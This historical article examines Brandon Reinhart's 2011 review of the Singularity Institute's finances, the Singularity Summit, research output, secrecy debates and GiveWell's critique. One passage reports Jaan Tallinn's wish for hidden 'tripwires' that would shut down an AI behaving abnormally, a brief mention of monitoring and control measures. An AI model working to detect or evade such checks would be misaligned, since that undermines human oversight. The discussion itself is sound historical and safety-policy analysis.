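# Brandon Reinhart's 2011 assessment of the Singularity Institute's programs, output and strategy

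## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and how Reinhart reviewed it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. It was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. In spring 2011 Brandon Reinhart, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, downloaded eight years of SIAI's tax returns, traced its income and spending, and posted the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He viewed SIAI favorably and decided to donate. He called its annual conference a success, listed its research without judging it, and offered some advice on strategy. SIAI staff and LessWrong readers replied at length. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which was examining SIAI at about the same time, was less favorable.

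### SIAI in early 2011

SIAI aimed to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or has its prospects permanently ruined. It worried particularly about AI that leaves "human abilities far behind," a phrase quoted in GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*. The staff's long-term answer was "Friendly AI", their name for a very capable AI whose goals are, and stay, good for people. They wanted someone to build it before anyone built an unfriendly AI. In 2011 they were not building Friendly AI and described their work as groundwork.

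Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI early that year, and his notes, Karnofsky (2011), describe the institute shortly before Reinhart reviewed it. The staff estimated spending at around $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Four full-time salaries came to about $226,000 a year, and a residential program for visitors cost about $15,000 a month. Both sides agreed to publish these figures as rough estimates. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page, the later tax return for 2010 shows expenses of $644,669 and revenue of $914,898, so the staff's estimates were too low for that year at least.

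Michael Vassar was SIAI's president and Amy Willey its chief operating officer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, was its public face, largely through the "Sequences", a long series of online essays on how to reason well. Many readers of those essays were on LessWrong, which SIAI had helped found in 2009. Reinhart therefore wrote about SIAI on a site with close ties to it, for an audience that included its donors and employees.

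SIAI ran many activities for its size. The Singularity Summit, a public conference on future technology, had taken place every year since 2006. The Visiting Fellows program, begun in 2009, brought people to live and work with the staff for weeks or months. Murray told Karnofsky that the program would end in its current form in March 2011. Its successor was a Rationality Boot Camp, which SIAI advertised as an experiment with ten places, running from June to mid-August. A one-week mini-camp in Berkeley would come just before it.

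Staff worked on decision theory and on what they called friendliness theory. A main question in friendliness theory was how a system could keep rewriting its own code while holding to one overall goal. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get SIAI's ideas into academic venues. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Vassar also wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the literature on popular but confusing subjects such as nutrition, but this was still only an idea and needed funding.

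### How the review came about

Reinhart's review was prompted by a LessWrong post from the pseudonymous writer gwern. On 24 April 2011, gwern announced an essay on the finances of the Girl Scouts, *Are Girl Scout Cookies Deliciously Evil?*, and offered it as a demonstration that anyone could investigate a charity without relying on GiveWell. Gwern also complained that people kept asking questions about SIAI that they could have answered from its public filings, but for the time being left readers to examine those filings themselves.

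SIAI had announced the mini-camp the same day. Reinhart had already read about the Visiting Fellows program and the boot camp and thought SIAI might be worth supporting, so he made a public pledge in the comments. In the review he describes it as a promise to donate enough to send someone to the camp. But SIAI was already covering room, board and tuition, and his comment on *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011) offered only to pay for one other participant's flight from within the continental United States. He fulfilled the pledge with a $275 donation. He had considered earmarking the money but dropped the idea after starting on the tax returns, because he thought SIAI used its funds efficiently and would know better than he did where to put them.

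The review opens with a disclaimer that Reinhart was not affiliated with SIAI, had not donated to it before writing, and had already made the pledge. A reader of his earlier draft had asked him to state the first two. The disclaimer does not mention that he had applied for a place at the mini-camp, although the pledge comment says so in its first sentence. He got one of just over 20 places, for which SIAI received 112 applications. This does not make him an insider, but it does mean he was already drawn to the organization when he came to the returns. He told readers that he now believed donating was valuable and that he could not hide this belief in his writing.

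### From spreadsheet to published review

Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file a tax return called Form 990 each year, showing their income, spending, officers' pay and main programs. Smaller organizations can file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. Reinhart downloaded SIAI's returns for 2002 to 2009 from two public archives, GuideStar and the Foundation Center. The returns for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008 were the short form, which gave him less detail for those years. He had nothing for 2000 or 2001 and left those rows of his spreadsheet blank.

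In the spreadsheet, Reinhart recorded revenue by source, expenses by type, the larger donors he could identify, and what each officer earned. He then checked that each year's opening balance plus revenue minus expenses equaled its closing balance, and that the closing balance matched the next year's opening balance. He found two discrepancies.

The first gap was trivial. SIAI's 2004 return gave a closing balance of $32,445.76, while Reinhart calculated $32,450.41, and the 2005 return opened with the right figure. (He reports the difference as $4.86, but his numbers differ by $4.65.) The second gap was $70,179. The 2006 return opened with $95,105, but he expected $165,284. He noticed that SIAI had estimated its 2005 program expenses at $72,000 and inferred that it had failed to deduct most of them from that year's balance. His guess is plausible, and later returns added up, which supports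 it. But the shortfall and the expense estimate differ by $1,821, and their similarity alone does not establish the cause.

According to his own log, Reinhart posted a first version, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), in LessWrong's discussion section on 25 April. He warned that he had never worked with "somewhat hairy" nonprofit tax documents before and asked readers to double-check him. He put question marks by both balance discrepancies and asked for someone else to verify them. Over the next two days he corrected an error about Yudkowsky's pay, extended the tables back to 2002 after a commenter pointed out that the earlier returns were available, and added more data on donors and officers. When a reader urged him to move the post to the front page, he said he wanted independent checks on a few points first.

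Reinhart posted the finished review on 2 May 2011 at 07:08 UTC, about a week after gwern's suggestion. Two items on the draft's to-do list, an analysis of program spending and an index of milestones, became the review's sections on the Summit and on SIAI's output, the latter with a list of papers and talks. Reinhart cut a set of fundraising ideas for LessWrong members, which included grant writing, prize competitions and a software product. He also removed the question marks on the two filing errors. The draft had said that Yudkowsky and Vassar each reported 60-hour weeks. The review omits this, and a reply to it gives 40 hours for Vassar, citing the 2009 return.

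### The $83,934 mistake

The error about Yudkowsky's pay shows how a careful amateur can misread a Form 990 and how quickly the mistake can be corrected when the draft is open.

SIAI's 2009 return listed Yudkowsky's compensation as $95,550 in the section on officers. In the section where charities describe their main program accomplishments and the expense of each, SIAI entered $83,934 next to a passage about Yudkowsky finishing the Sequences and preparing a book from them. Reinhart took the $83,934 for a bonus on top of the compensation, which would have brought Yudkowsky's total to $179,484 in a year when SIAI's gross receipts were $631,794.

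Some readers of the draft were appalled. One, who had donated to SIAI before, called it the worst thing they had ever learned about the organization. Another called $180,000 "ludicrous" and pointed out that it would be a large share of the year's fundraising. Gwern, who had skimmed the filings earlier, thought the draft was sound apart from "that Sequences thing."

Yudkowsky replied that there had been no such payment. He had received only his standard salary, and he supposed that someone had entered it as the cost of the Sequences. Reinhart rechecked the form and found that he had counted some spending twice. The program section lists spending by project, and the same money appears elsewhere in the return by type, such as salaries and travel. He wrote that if he had totaled the program section, he would have caught the error and seen that the total does not feed into the main accounts. He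 corrected the draft the same day and apologized. Yudkowsky told him no apology was needed, because Reinhart had written "without malice." The reader who had said "ludicrous" gave SIAI $10, partly as a penance.

The process worked quickly, but it depended on the man whose pay was in question, who happened to be reading and knew the answer. Readers would have been less likely to correct an error that flattered SIAI, or one in an account nobody on the site remembered. The episode also weakens Reinhart's explanation of the $70,179 gap in the 2005 and 2006 balances, since the $72,000 he used to explain it comes from the same program section of an earlier return.

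### What the returns could not show

Reinhart could establish several facts that a donor should care about from SIAI's Form 990 returns. SIAI depended on a few large donors, had taken in more than it spent in every year but 2008, and did not hold enough to cover a year's costs. He could not have learned from financial data whether the Summit had changed what anyone did about AI, or whether a visiting fellow's paper was correct.

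Even the spending categories can mislead. The review reports $101,577 as the cost of the 2007 Summit but adds that the sum is spread over several sections of the return. Payment for Yudkowsky's research appeared as grants up to 2005 and as an officer's salary from 2006, though he was a researcher throughout. Reinhart counted it in SIAI's favor that officers' pay had fallen while programs grew, and he called the allocation of funds "highly efficient." But officers' pay included the salary of Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, so a fall in it did not necessarily mean lower overhead.

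Charity evaluators had already warned against this kind of inference. In a December 2009 statement, which *Efficient Charity* quotes, six groups called overhead ratios and executive salaries "useless for evaluating a nonprofit's impact." The six included GiveWell and GuideStar, where Reinhart got some of his documents. *The Trouble With Charity Navigator* (2012) later made the same complaint about a popular rating site, which had based its scores on Form 990 data without accounting for what donations accomplish.

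Reinhart acknowledged in *SIAI—An Examination* that "tax documents can only tell us so much," and he listed finding a way for donors to verify the value of SIAI's core research as a next step. He also asked SIAI to itemize its program expenses in more detail than the law required. One commenter thanked him for the overview but had reached a different conclusion and wanted more on whether the spending was useful.

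The returns also stopped at 2009, but some of the review's most encouraging statements concern 2010. Citing conversations with SIAI members, Reinhart wrote that 2010 appeared to be SIAI's best year yet in both the amount given and the number of individual donors. His figures for individual donations that year came from SIAI's own web page. He also reported, without naming a source, that the 2010 Summit had produced a surplus, though in a draft a week earlier he had described it as "nearly breaking even." His source was most likely SIAI's staff, since the 2010 return was not yet available and they had told Karnofsky that the Summit was slightly revenue-positive.

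The 2010 return supports part of the claim about donations. It shows revenue of $914,898, well above the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey had reported to GiveWell for 2009. ProPublica's summary figures do not include a count of donors, so SIAI is still the only source for the other half of the claim.

Reinhart had told a reader that he would update the review once the 2010 documents were out. On 13 December 2011 he added a notice at the top saying that an update was in progress and should be ready "by the end of the week or sooner." The post still has the notice but not the update. Its analysis of tax returns ends with 2009, and its list of 2010 achievements is marked as pending. One of his warnings would still have applied after the update, because SIAI ended 2010 with net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

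## The case for the Singularity Summit

Reinhart's strongest claim in *SIAI—An Examination* is about the Singularity Summit, which he called "a particular success that should be acknowledged." His experience of game-industry conferences had led him to expect it to lose money, but he found that it had begun to pay for itself. He concluded that SIAI was getting its public outreach for free. He thought the outreach would bring in people and donations and make it easier for experts to work on the dangers of AI. He wrote that losing the Summit "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future," but SIAI sold it nineteen months later.

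### The Summit's finances

SIAI started the Summit with Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006, holding the first one at Stanford University. Kurzweil was a popularizer of the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. From 2009 the Summit alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to MIRI's history of the Summit, it had about 25 speakers over two days each year and usually drew over 800 people. SIAI's *Strategic Plan* (2011) puts attendance at about 1,000. Reinhart took his yearly attendance figures from estimates in the tax returns and repeated a claim that the 2010 Summit was the largest so far. He added that recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people online.

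Entry to the Summit was free until 2008, when SIAI began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. Reinhart wrote that costs rose every year but that fees and sponsorship kept pace. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. He also wrote that SIAI first received program revenue in 2007 and that all such revenue came from the Summit. This is hard to reconcile with free entry and no sponsors that year, and he did not explain the discrepancy.

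The surplus that Reinhart reported for 2010 is difficult to confirm. SIAI's staff, who were probably his source, had told Karnofsky it was slight, and in August 2011 the *Strategic Plan* still described the Summit only as "beginning to yield a profit." ProPublica's summary of the 2010 return lists $158,891 in program service revenue, presumably most or all of it from the Summit, but does not list the Summit's costs. SIAI spent $443,469 that year on everything other than executive pay, so the Summit could have made either a profit or a loss.

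The size of the Summit's surplus also depends on whose time is counted as a cost. Amy Willey organized the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), while earning around $50,000 a year as chief operating officer. If she spent half her year on the conference and SIAI did not count that time, the real cost was about $25,000 higher, which could easily exceed a surplus that SIAI itself called slight. Vassar also worked on the conference.

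Reinhart wrote that the conference "doesn't really impact the SIAI budget." But the *Strategic Plan* lists renting event spaces and making payroll as causes of "recurring cash-flow pinches", and proposes lines of credit to smooth them out. SIAI seems to have been frugal. A commenter told Reinhart that in 2010 it had served food and coffee at a nearby Boudin, a bakery café, to avoid the hotel's more expensive catering. The Summit probably came close to covering its direct costs that year, so it was cheap outreach, though not quite the free outreach Reinhart described.

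### Networks, press coverage and future shock

If a conference takes nothing from other programs, any donor or researcher it attracts is a gain. Reinhart thought that attendees got at least as much from meeting each other as from the talks, and that these contacts would later lead to donations and joint work. He also valued the skill of running a conference, since SIAI could use it for other events.

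Reinhart gave particular weight to press coverage. The Summit had drawn articles in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *TIME*, and he expected such coverage to make strange ideas respectable. He drew on Yudkowsky's "future shock levels", which sort people by the most radical technology they can contemplate calmly, from everyday technology at the bottom to the singularity at level four. In this scheme, a gap of one level between speaker and listener produces enthusiasm, and a gap of two produces either wild enthusiasm or disbelief. A gap of three frightens the listener, and a gap of four "can get you burned at the stake."

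Reinhart reasoned that favorable coverage would narrow the gap between futurists and everyone else. Experts who wanted to help but feared "social condemnation" would then be more willing to do core research. Curious people would start breaking the problems into parts. A few would move from "far mode" to "near mode", LessWrong's terms for vague thinking about distant things and practical thinking about near ones.

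The scale is an informal observation about conversations, and Reinhart cited no evidence that press coverage moves people up it. The scale could even weaken his case, because a magazine article about the singularity reaches many readers who are three or four levels below its subject and who, by Yudkowsky's rule, will be frightened. Coverage would help only if it introduced people to the ideas in small steps.

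The Summit's program may have done some of that. The 2010 talks covered energy, brain–machine interfaces and a mouse that regenerates tissue, all of which are easier to accept than superhuman AI. But this breadth left less room for SIAI's central concern. Of the 21 sessions that MIRI lists for that year, only one, David Hanson's "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.," has AI risk or Friendly AI in its title. Yudkowsky's talk was called "Simplified humanism and positive futurism." Some speakers may have discussed risk under other titles, but someone could have attended most of the 2010 Summit without learning much about why SIAI existed.

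### Did the outreach reduce risk?

Attendance and press coverage show that people heard about the Summit's subjects, but SIAI also needed some of them to do something useful about AI as a result. Reinhart knew such effects were hard to trace. He wrote that many of a conference's benefits come "downstream of the actual event", and that the Summit would not itself solve problems or test theories. He still offered it as an example of efficient work on existential risk, citing its income, audience and publicity as evidence.

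SIAI had some better evidence in its speakers' later work. The *Strategic Plan* names the philosopher David Chalmers, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who went on to produce important work relevant to SIAI's mission. Chalmers is the best example of the respectable expert attention that Reinhart hoped for. He spoke at the 2009 Summit, and MIRI later credited his two papers on the singularity with introducing the topic to mainstream philosophers. But MIRI attributed the connection to Vassar's relationships with academics and did not say what part the Summit played. The Summit can hardly have sparked Omohundro's interest, since his talk there in 2007 was already about self-improving AI.

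The networks could also have effects that SIAI did not want. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, both spoke in 2010. Hassabis proposed "a new approach to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. SIAI feared that someone would build such a system too soon. A conference that brought AI developers together with investors and engineers might help the developers as much as it helped people working on safety. We can't tell from a list of talks what came of these meetings, but Reinhart considered only the helpful effects.

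Karnofsky doubted that the speakers' prestige was much evidence about SIAI. In his interview with the staff, he said that many impressive people had loose connections to the institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. SIAI replied by naming Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might change his mind.

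These endorsements are real, but neither is good evidence for the Summit, because Thiel helped found it and Tallinn first appears among its speakers in 2011, after he had begun donating.

Karnofsky's own case is also discouraging. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell, he said he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to consider it, although he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, he said he still endorsed everything in the post. He is only one person, but he took the risks of AI seriously and was open to persuasion, so he was the sort of outsider the Summit should have been able to win over.

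One commenter on the review argued that the Summit was worthwhile even to someone who thinks a singularity very unlikely, because it spreads interesting ideas about technology and encourages interdisciplinary thinking that might not happen otherwise. The commenter had thought the Summits lost money and would have supported them anyway. This is a reasonable defense of the conference but a weaker reason to donate to SIAI. Donors who wanted to reduce existential risk would still need to know whether the Summit did so, and those who just wanted good public discussion of technology had many other places to give.

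Reinhart compared the Summit's income with its costs but did not ask what else Willey and Vassar might have achieved in the same months, which is the largest gap in his case. MIRI's farewell tribute to Vassar offers a partial comparison. In it, MIRI praises the Summit but suggests that his most significant contribution "may be the creation of a street-level movement", beginning with a community he started building in New York in 2006 and 2007. MIRI says that Willey, Carl Shulman and Jasen Murray were all early members who later joined the staff. The tribute is not a careful evaluation, but it suggests that local groups were at least a serious alternative to the Summit for finding people.

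### The sale to Singularity University

In August 2011 SIAI's expectations were still close to Reinhart's. The *Strategic Plan* called the Summit a growing source of funding that could expand without more money. SIAI wanted more corporate sponsors and was willing to expand the Summit abroad if the events could be profitable. Late that year Singularity University, a California organization that taught students and business leaders about fast-changing technologies, approached SIAI about buying the conference. Kurzweil was the university's co-founder and chancellor. SIAI ran its last Summit in San Francisco in October 2012, and the sale closed in December.

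Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain. SIAI agreed to change its name and to remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years." Luke Muehlhauser, who had succeeded Vassar as head of SIAI, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organizations. Singularity University planned to expand the Summit and organize it around its own courses, which ranged from energy and medicine to entrepreneurship and design.

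Muehlhauser explained the change of strategy in SIAI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement. Its community was now big enough to include researchers worth hiring, if SIAI could afford them, so he declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team rather than to daily operations. This partly supports Reinhart, because SIAI agreed that events like the Summit had built a useful network. But Reinhart expected network-building to stay valuable each year, whereas SIAI decided that it had enough supporters and now had a greater need for money to hire researchers.

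Reinhart had predicted that, "with careful stewardship", the Summit could grow into a reliable annual source of revenue. ProPublica's figures show how SIAI's program income developed:

| Year | Program service revenue | Share of total revenue | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | 17.4% | $756,002 |
| 2011 | $282,134 | 29.8% | $664,211 |
| 2012 | $295,086 | 18.1% | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,203 | 0.1% | $1,329,419 |

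For two years Reinhart seemed right, at least about gross revenue. In 2011 program income rose by more than donations fell. But the figures leave out the Summit's costs, and those for 2011 and 2012 may include fees from SIAI's rationality training, which moved to a separate organization around the time of the sale. SIAI as a whole ran a deficit of $9,388 in 2011, so the extra revenue did not give it the reserves he wanted it to build.

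SIAI then chose to sell the Summit, which ended this income. MIRI called the deal "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", comparing it to founders selling their company. Neither organization's announcement gives a price. The tax returns show asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in the previous two years. ProPublica's summary does not identify the assets, but if they were all the Summit and the brand, SIAI received about $698,000, more than twice its program revenue for 2012. Reinhart was therefore right that the Summit had become a valuable asset, but his forecast of annual income held for less than two years. He had also counted the skill of running conferences as a benefit, but most of that skill left with Willey, who moved to Michigan and stopped working for the institute. MIRI went back to relying almost entirely on donations, which made up 70% of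 its revenue in 2011 and more than 95% in every year from 2015 to 2020.

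## Research output and the Visiting Fellows program

Reinhart argued for the Summit at length but said little about SIAI's research. In *SIAI—An Examination*, the fullest entry in his list of SIAI's milestones is for 2009. It includes ten papers and talks, in wording he acknowledged copying from SIAI. He did not summarize or evaluate any of them. Some of his readers wanted an evaluation, as did Karnofsky, whose own evaluations in 2011 and 2012 were mostly unfavorable.

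### The ten titles from 2009

Five of the ten titles are papers. SIAI's staff and associates presented four of them at two conferences on computing and philosophy, one in Europe and one in the Asia-Pacific region. Of these four papers, one is about forecasting AI, one about arms control and two about the ethics of machines. The fifth, a mathematical paper by Visiting Fellow Peter de Blanc, is listed without a venue.

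The other five are talks. Anna Salamon gave one by invitation at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. She gave two more at SIAI's own Summit, where Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, then SIAI's director of research, gave one each. The Summit talks show what SIAI was thinking about, but they are not evidence that outsiders valued the work.

In "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions," Carl Shulman considers whether rival countries could agree to restrain a race to build the first AI capable of an intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical process in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and its abilities grow very quickly. A country that expects the first such system to bring decisive power has a reason to hurry and neglect safety.

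De Blanc's paper, "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence," proves that, under certain assumptions, an idealized agent can't rank its actions if utility has no upper limit. The agent gives a probability p(h) to every hypothesis h about its world that a computer program could express, with higher probabilities for simpler hypotheses. It rates an action by its expected utility, the sum of p(h) × U(h) over all the hypotheses, where U(h) is how good the result would be if h were true. But a short program can describe an enormous number, so some fairly simple hypotheses imply enormous utilities. Without an upper limit, these utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the sum has no definite value. One way to avoid the problem is to put a ceiling on utility.

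Both papers bear on SIAI's mission, but a donor could not have learned much about them from their titles. Reinhart's layout also makes it hard to see who did the work. The list, headed "Papers and talks from SIAI fellows," directly follows his entry on the Visiting Fellows program, but in it he identifies only de Blanc as a Visiting Fellow.

Reinhart thought 2009 had been cheaper and more productive than 2008. He cited the larger Summit and the creation of the Visiting Fellows program, but did not mention the papers. He listed no papers for 2008, so readers could not compare the two years' research. Starting a program is also weak evidence of productivity until it has produced something.

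Reinhart knew that this part of his review was thin. With advice from LessWrong member John Salvatier, he suggested finding out whether SIAI was actively working in each research area it had identified and whether it had "a game plan" for particular problems. He also asked SIAI to tell donors more about what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were doing. He wrote that SIAI was building one community to solve hard problems and another to pay for the work, and that the people paying would be more likely to continue if they could see what was happening.

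### The Visiting Fellows program

According to Reinhart, the program was for graduate and undergraduate students in AI-related fields, who would develop talks and papers. SIAI's web page eventually listed 27 fellows, who had studied at universities including Harvard, Stanford, Yale, Cambridge and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

Jasen Murray, who ran the program, told Karnofsky in an interview that the fellows were trying to model friendliness in early 2011. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, and what it implies about humanity's chances of settling other stars. He said they had also worked on ways to increase human intelligence and on "updateless" decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it made any observations, instead of choosing again after each one.

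The program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, which was more than a third of the staff's estimate of SIAI's total spending. Murray, de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk each received $1,500 a month plus room and board, and the others received only room and board. Stipends made up $4,500 of the monthly cost, and most of the rest presumably went on housing and food.

SIAI told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations." It gave no figures and did not say which donations it was counting. Some of those donors might have given anyway, since people who apply to live with a charity's staff are likely to be supporters already. Even if the claim is correct, it shows only that the program was good at finding donors, not that the fellows' research was useful.

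The program helped SIAI recruit researchers. De Blanc appears as a Visiting Fellow in the 2009 list and as a research fellow in Karnofsky's notes, by which time he had submitted a paper to a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). But in a 2012 LessWrong discussion, people close to SIAI disagreed about whether recruitment had been the aim. One recalled that the program was largely meant to develop people for useful roles, including as replacements for the existing managers. Another, who had offered to help run the organization, doubted this. That person remembered an internal scoring system that rewarded conference papers and LessWrong "karma" (points from other users' votes), but not management or improving the organization.

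The Rationality Boot Camp replaced the Visiting Fellows program in 2011. Money and staff time moved from visitors' research to training in how to think, which was even harder for donors to evaluate than a list of papers.

### Unwritten arguments and secrecy

One of Reinhart's commenters wanted SIAI to write down its reasons for its controversial views about AI, such as "hard takeoff", the idea that AI could go from modest to overwhelming abilities too fast for people to react. In conversation, Yudkowsky seemed to take a lot for granted that the commenter had never seen him explain in print. The commenter wanted to check these views before donating "really substantial amounts", because SIAI might be wasting its time if they were wrong.

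The reply can't have helped the commenter much. Someone who had written extensively on these questions offered to discuss them in person, but would not post even a preview because early release "would ruin their potential impact." The material was going into a book that needed more funding, so the commenter would have had to wait for that funding to read the arguments.

SIAI's more serious reason for keeping some of its technical work private was that reckless developers could use it too. SIAI told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could "work directly against our mission."

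Karnofsky was skeptical because he thought a group with unique insights into AGI should be able to produce something valuable in "benign areas" such as speech recognition or translation, which would bring in money and prestige and test the group's abilities. SIAI disagreed but said it was still discussing the question. Its caution looks better now, because translation was not safely separate from AGI. In 2017 researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

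The argument continued in the comments on Reinhart's review. One commenter objected that if SIAI kept its techniques secret, it would lose the criticism it needed to avoid a catastrophic mistake. Another argued that sharing requires sacrifice and is therefore a credible way for well-meaning groups to show each other that they can cooperate, while secrecy makes a group look selfish. The reply was that careless or malicious groups would read the same publications and give nothing back.

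One defender of secrecy offered some deliberately exaggerated numbers. In this example, SIAI's AI has an 80% chance of being unfriendly, and anyone else's has more than a 99% chance. SIAI has a 10% chance of finishing first if it keeps its designs secret, but less than 1% if it publishes them. The chance that SIAI builds a friendly AI first is then 2% with secrecy (0.10 × 0.20) and less than 0.2% without it. But the commenter assumed that publishing would leave the 80% and the 99% unchanged, which was the point in dispute. If outside criticism made SIAI's design safer, or if other developers adopted its safety ideas, publishing could easily give better odds of a friendly AI.

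SIAI could have compromised by publishing its work on an AI's values and withholding its work on capabilities. Yudkowsky had already published a proposal about values, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But a friendly AI would also have to keep its values while rewriting itself. One commenter doubted that SIAI could publish a technical solution to that problem without also revealing the dangerous part, how an AI improves itself.

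SIAI left much of its strategic thinking unwritten for reasons other than the danger of helping AI developers. Luke Muehlhauser gave two in a November 2011 LessWrong discussion of SIAI's reputation for lacking rigor. He said that readers without enough background would think the ideas crazy, and that he expected to learn more from an hour each with two well-informed colleagues than from four hours of writing for strangers. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky had once made a similar excuse for not writing up his own decision theory. Public discussion of decision theory on LessWrong had then produced real progress and attracted people who became SIAI research associates. This is a good counterexample, though Muehlhauser pointed out that people can recognize a result much more easily in decision theory than in strategy.

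Secrecy also made SIAI harder to evaluate, because donors could not tell unpublished successes from no successes. In the same discussion, Shulman blamed "problems in recruiting and the policies of secrecy" for the lack of work that AI researchers could appreciate. Yudkowsky had done most of the technical work, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff, but had spent several years mainly on blogging and his book. Shulman also said that the philosopher David Chalmers considered SIAI's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that SIAI had not done more to communicate it to academics.

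### GiveWell's interviews in 2011

In his February 2011 interview, before Reinhart began his assessment, Karnofsky said he knew too little about AI to rely on his own opinion of SIAI's research. He looked instead for "impressive" achievements by the team, meaning things that many people had tried to do and few had managed, but he saw little of this kind. SIAI had no patents or commercial products to show him, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of doubtful relevance. He did not think the mission strictly required such things. But he thought that if the staff had rare insight and ability, they should be able to use them to produce something outsiders would recognize, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

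SIAI's staff mostly accepted this. They said they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky abandoned Flare, a programming language he had started, because he decided it solved the wrong problem. They were now trying to publish in traditional academic journals. Karnofsky understood the reasons but said he would wait for the achievements, which the staff called "a fair perspective as an outsider." Dropping Flare may well have been the right decision, but it could not count in SIAI's favor, since nobody knows whether Flare would have succeeded.

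Both sides also rejected the common argument that the stakes are high enough for SIAI to deserve money even if its chance of success is tiny. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a huge reward. De Blanc's theorem is about a closely related problem, that improbable promises can dominate the decisions of an agent with no limit on its utility.

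On 10 May, eight days after Reinhart's review appeared, Karnofsky spoke by phone to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose support SIAI had cited. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited transcript of the call, Tallinn said he knew little about SIAI's research output. He thought SIAI's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He wanted more practical tools, such as "tripwires" that an AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it behaved abnormally. He also vouched for the staff's intelligence and their grasp of the problems.

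Karnofsky thought it was too early for such tools and compared the effort to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put his chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease who should look for a cure even if the time was not ideal. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the framework itself. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

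Tallinn's answers are useful because he was a donor with reason to defend SIAI, yet he valued it mainly for its warnings and the ability of its staff. He named one tool he thought safety would require, a "reflectively consistent" decision theory for AI that can rewrite its own code, but SIAI was still working on it.

### The comparison with Oxford

That September, the LessWrong member Kaj Sotala (2011) made the kind of assessment that Reinhart had left out. Sotala wanted to decide where to donate, so *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* compared SIAI with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each had about three full-time staff for at least part of that period.

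| 2008–2010 | FHI | SIAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written work | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers, plus the Sequences |
| Citations by September 2011 | 59 for the articles, 15 for a report on brain emulation | 1 for the papers |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Wider audience | About 100 media appearances since January 2009 | Three annual Summits, over a million visitors to LessWrong |
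| Funding in or around 2009 | About $711,000 | $628,000 |

Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall" and thought it might be the better choice for donors, although SIAI concentrated more on AI. He acknowledged that the Sequences, about a million words long, might have more influence than everything else on both lists. The citation gap was also largely due to one article on cognitive enhancement, which had circulated as a draft since 2006 and accounted for 39 of FHI's 59 citations. A commenter noted that some FHI researchers wrote on subjects largely unrelated to existential risk, such as the philosophy of mind.

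SIAI still does badly on published research. It had almost as much money as FHI in 2009 and a similar number of full-time staff, so a lack of funds can explain only part of the difference. Another commenter objected to counting the 27 Visiting Fellows as an achievement. He wrote that they were an input, and that the entry would look the same if they had all "twiddled their thumbs all day."

### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reply

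In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SIAI. The post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. He still saw too few impressive achievements and thought SIAI published little per person. SIAI said it wanted to develop Friendly AI or the theory behind it, but its core staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky seemed more focused on popular books. The 2011 *Strategic Plan* had made SIAI more transparent, but the plan's goals were routine, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

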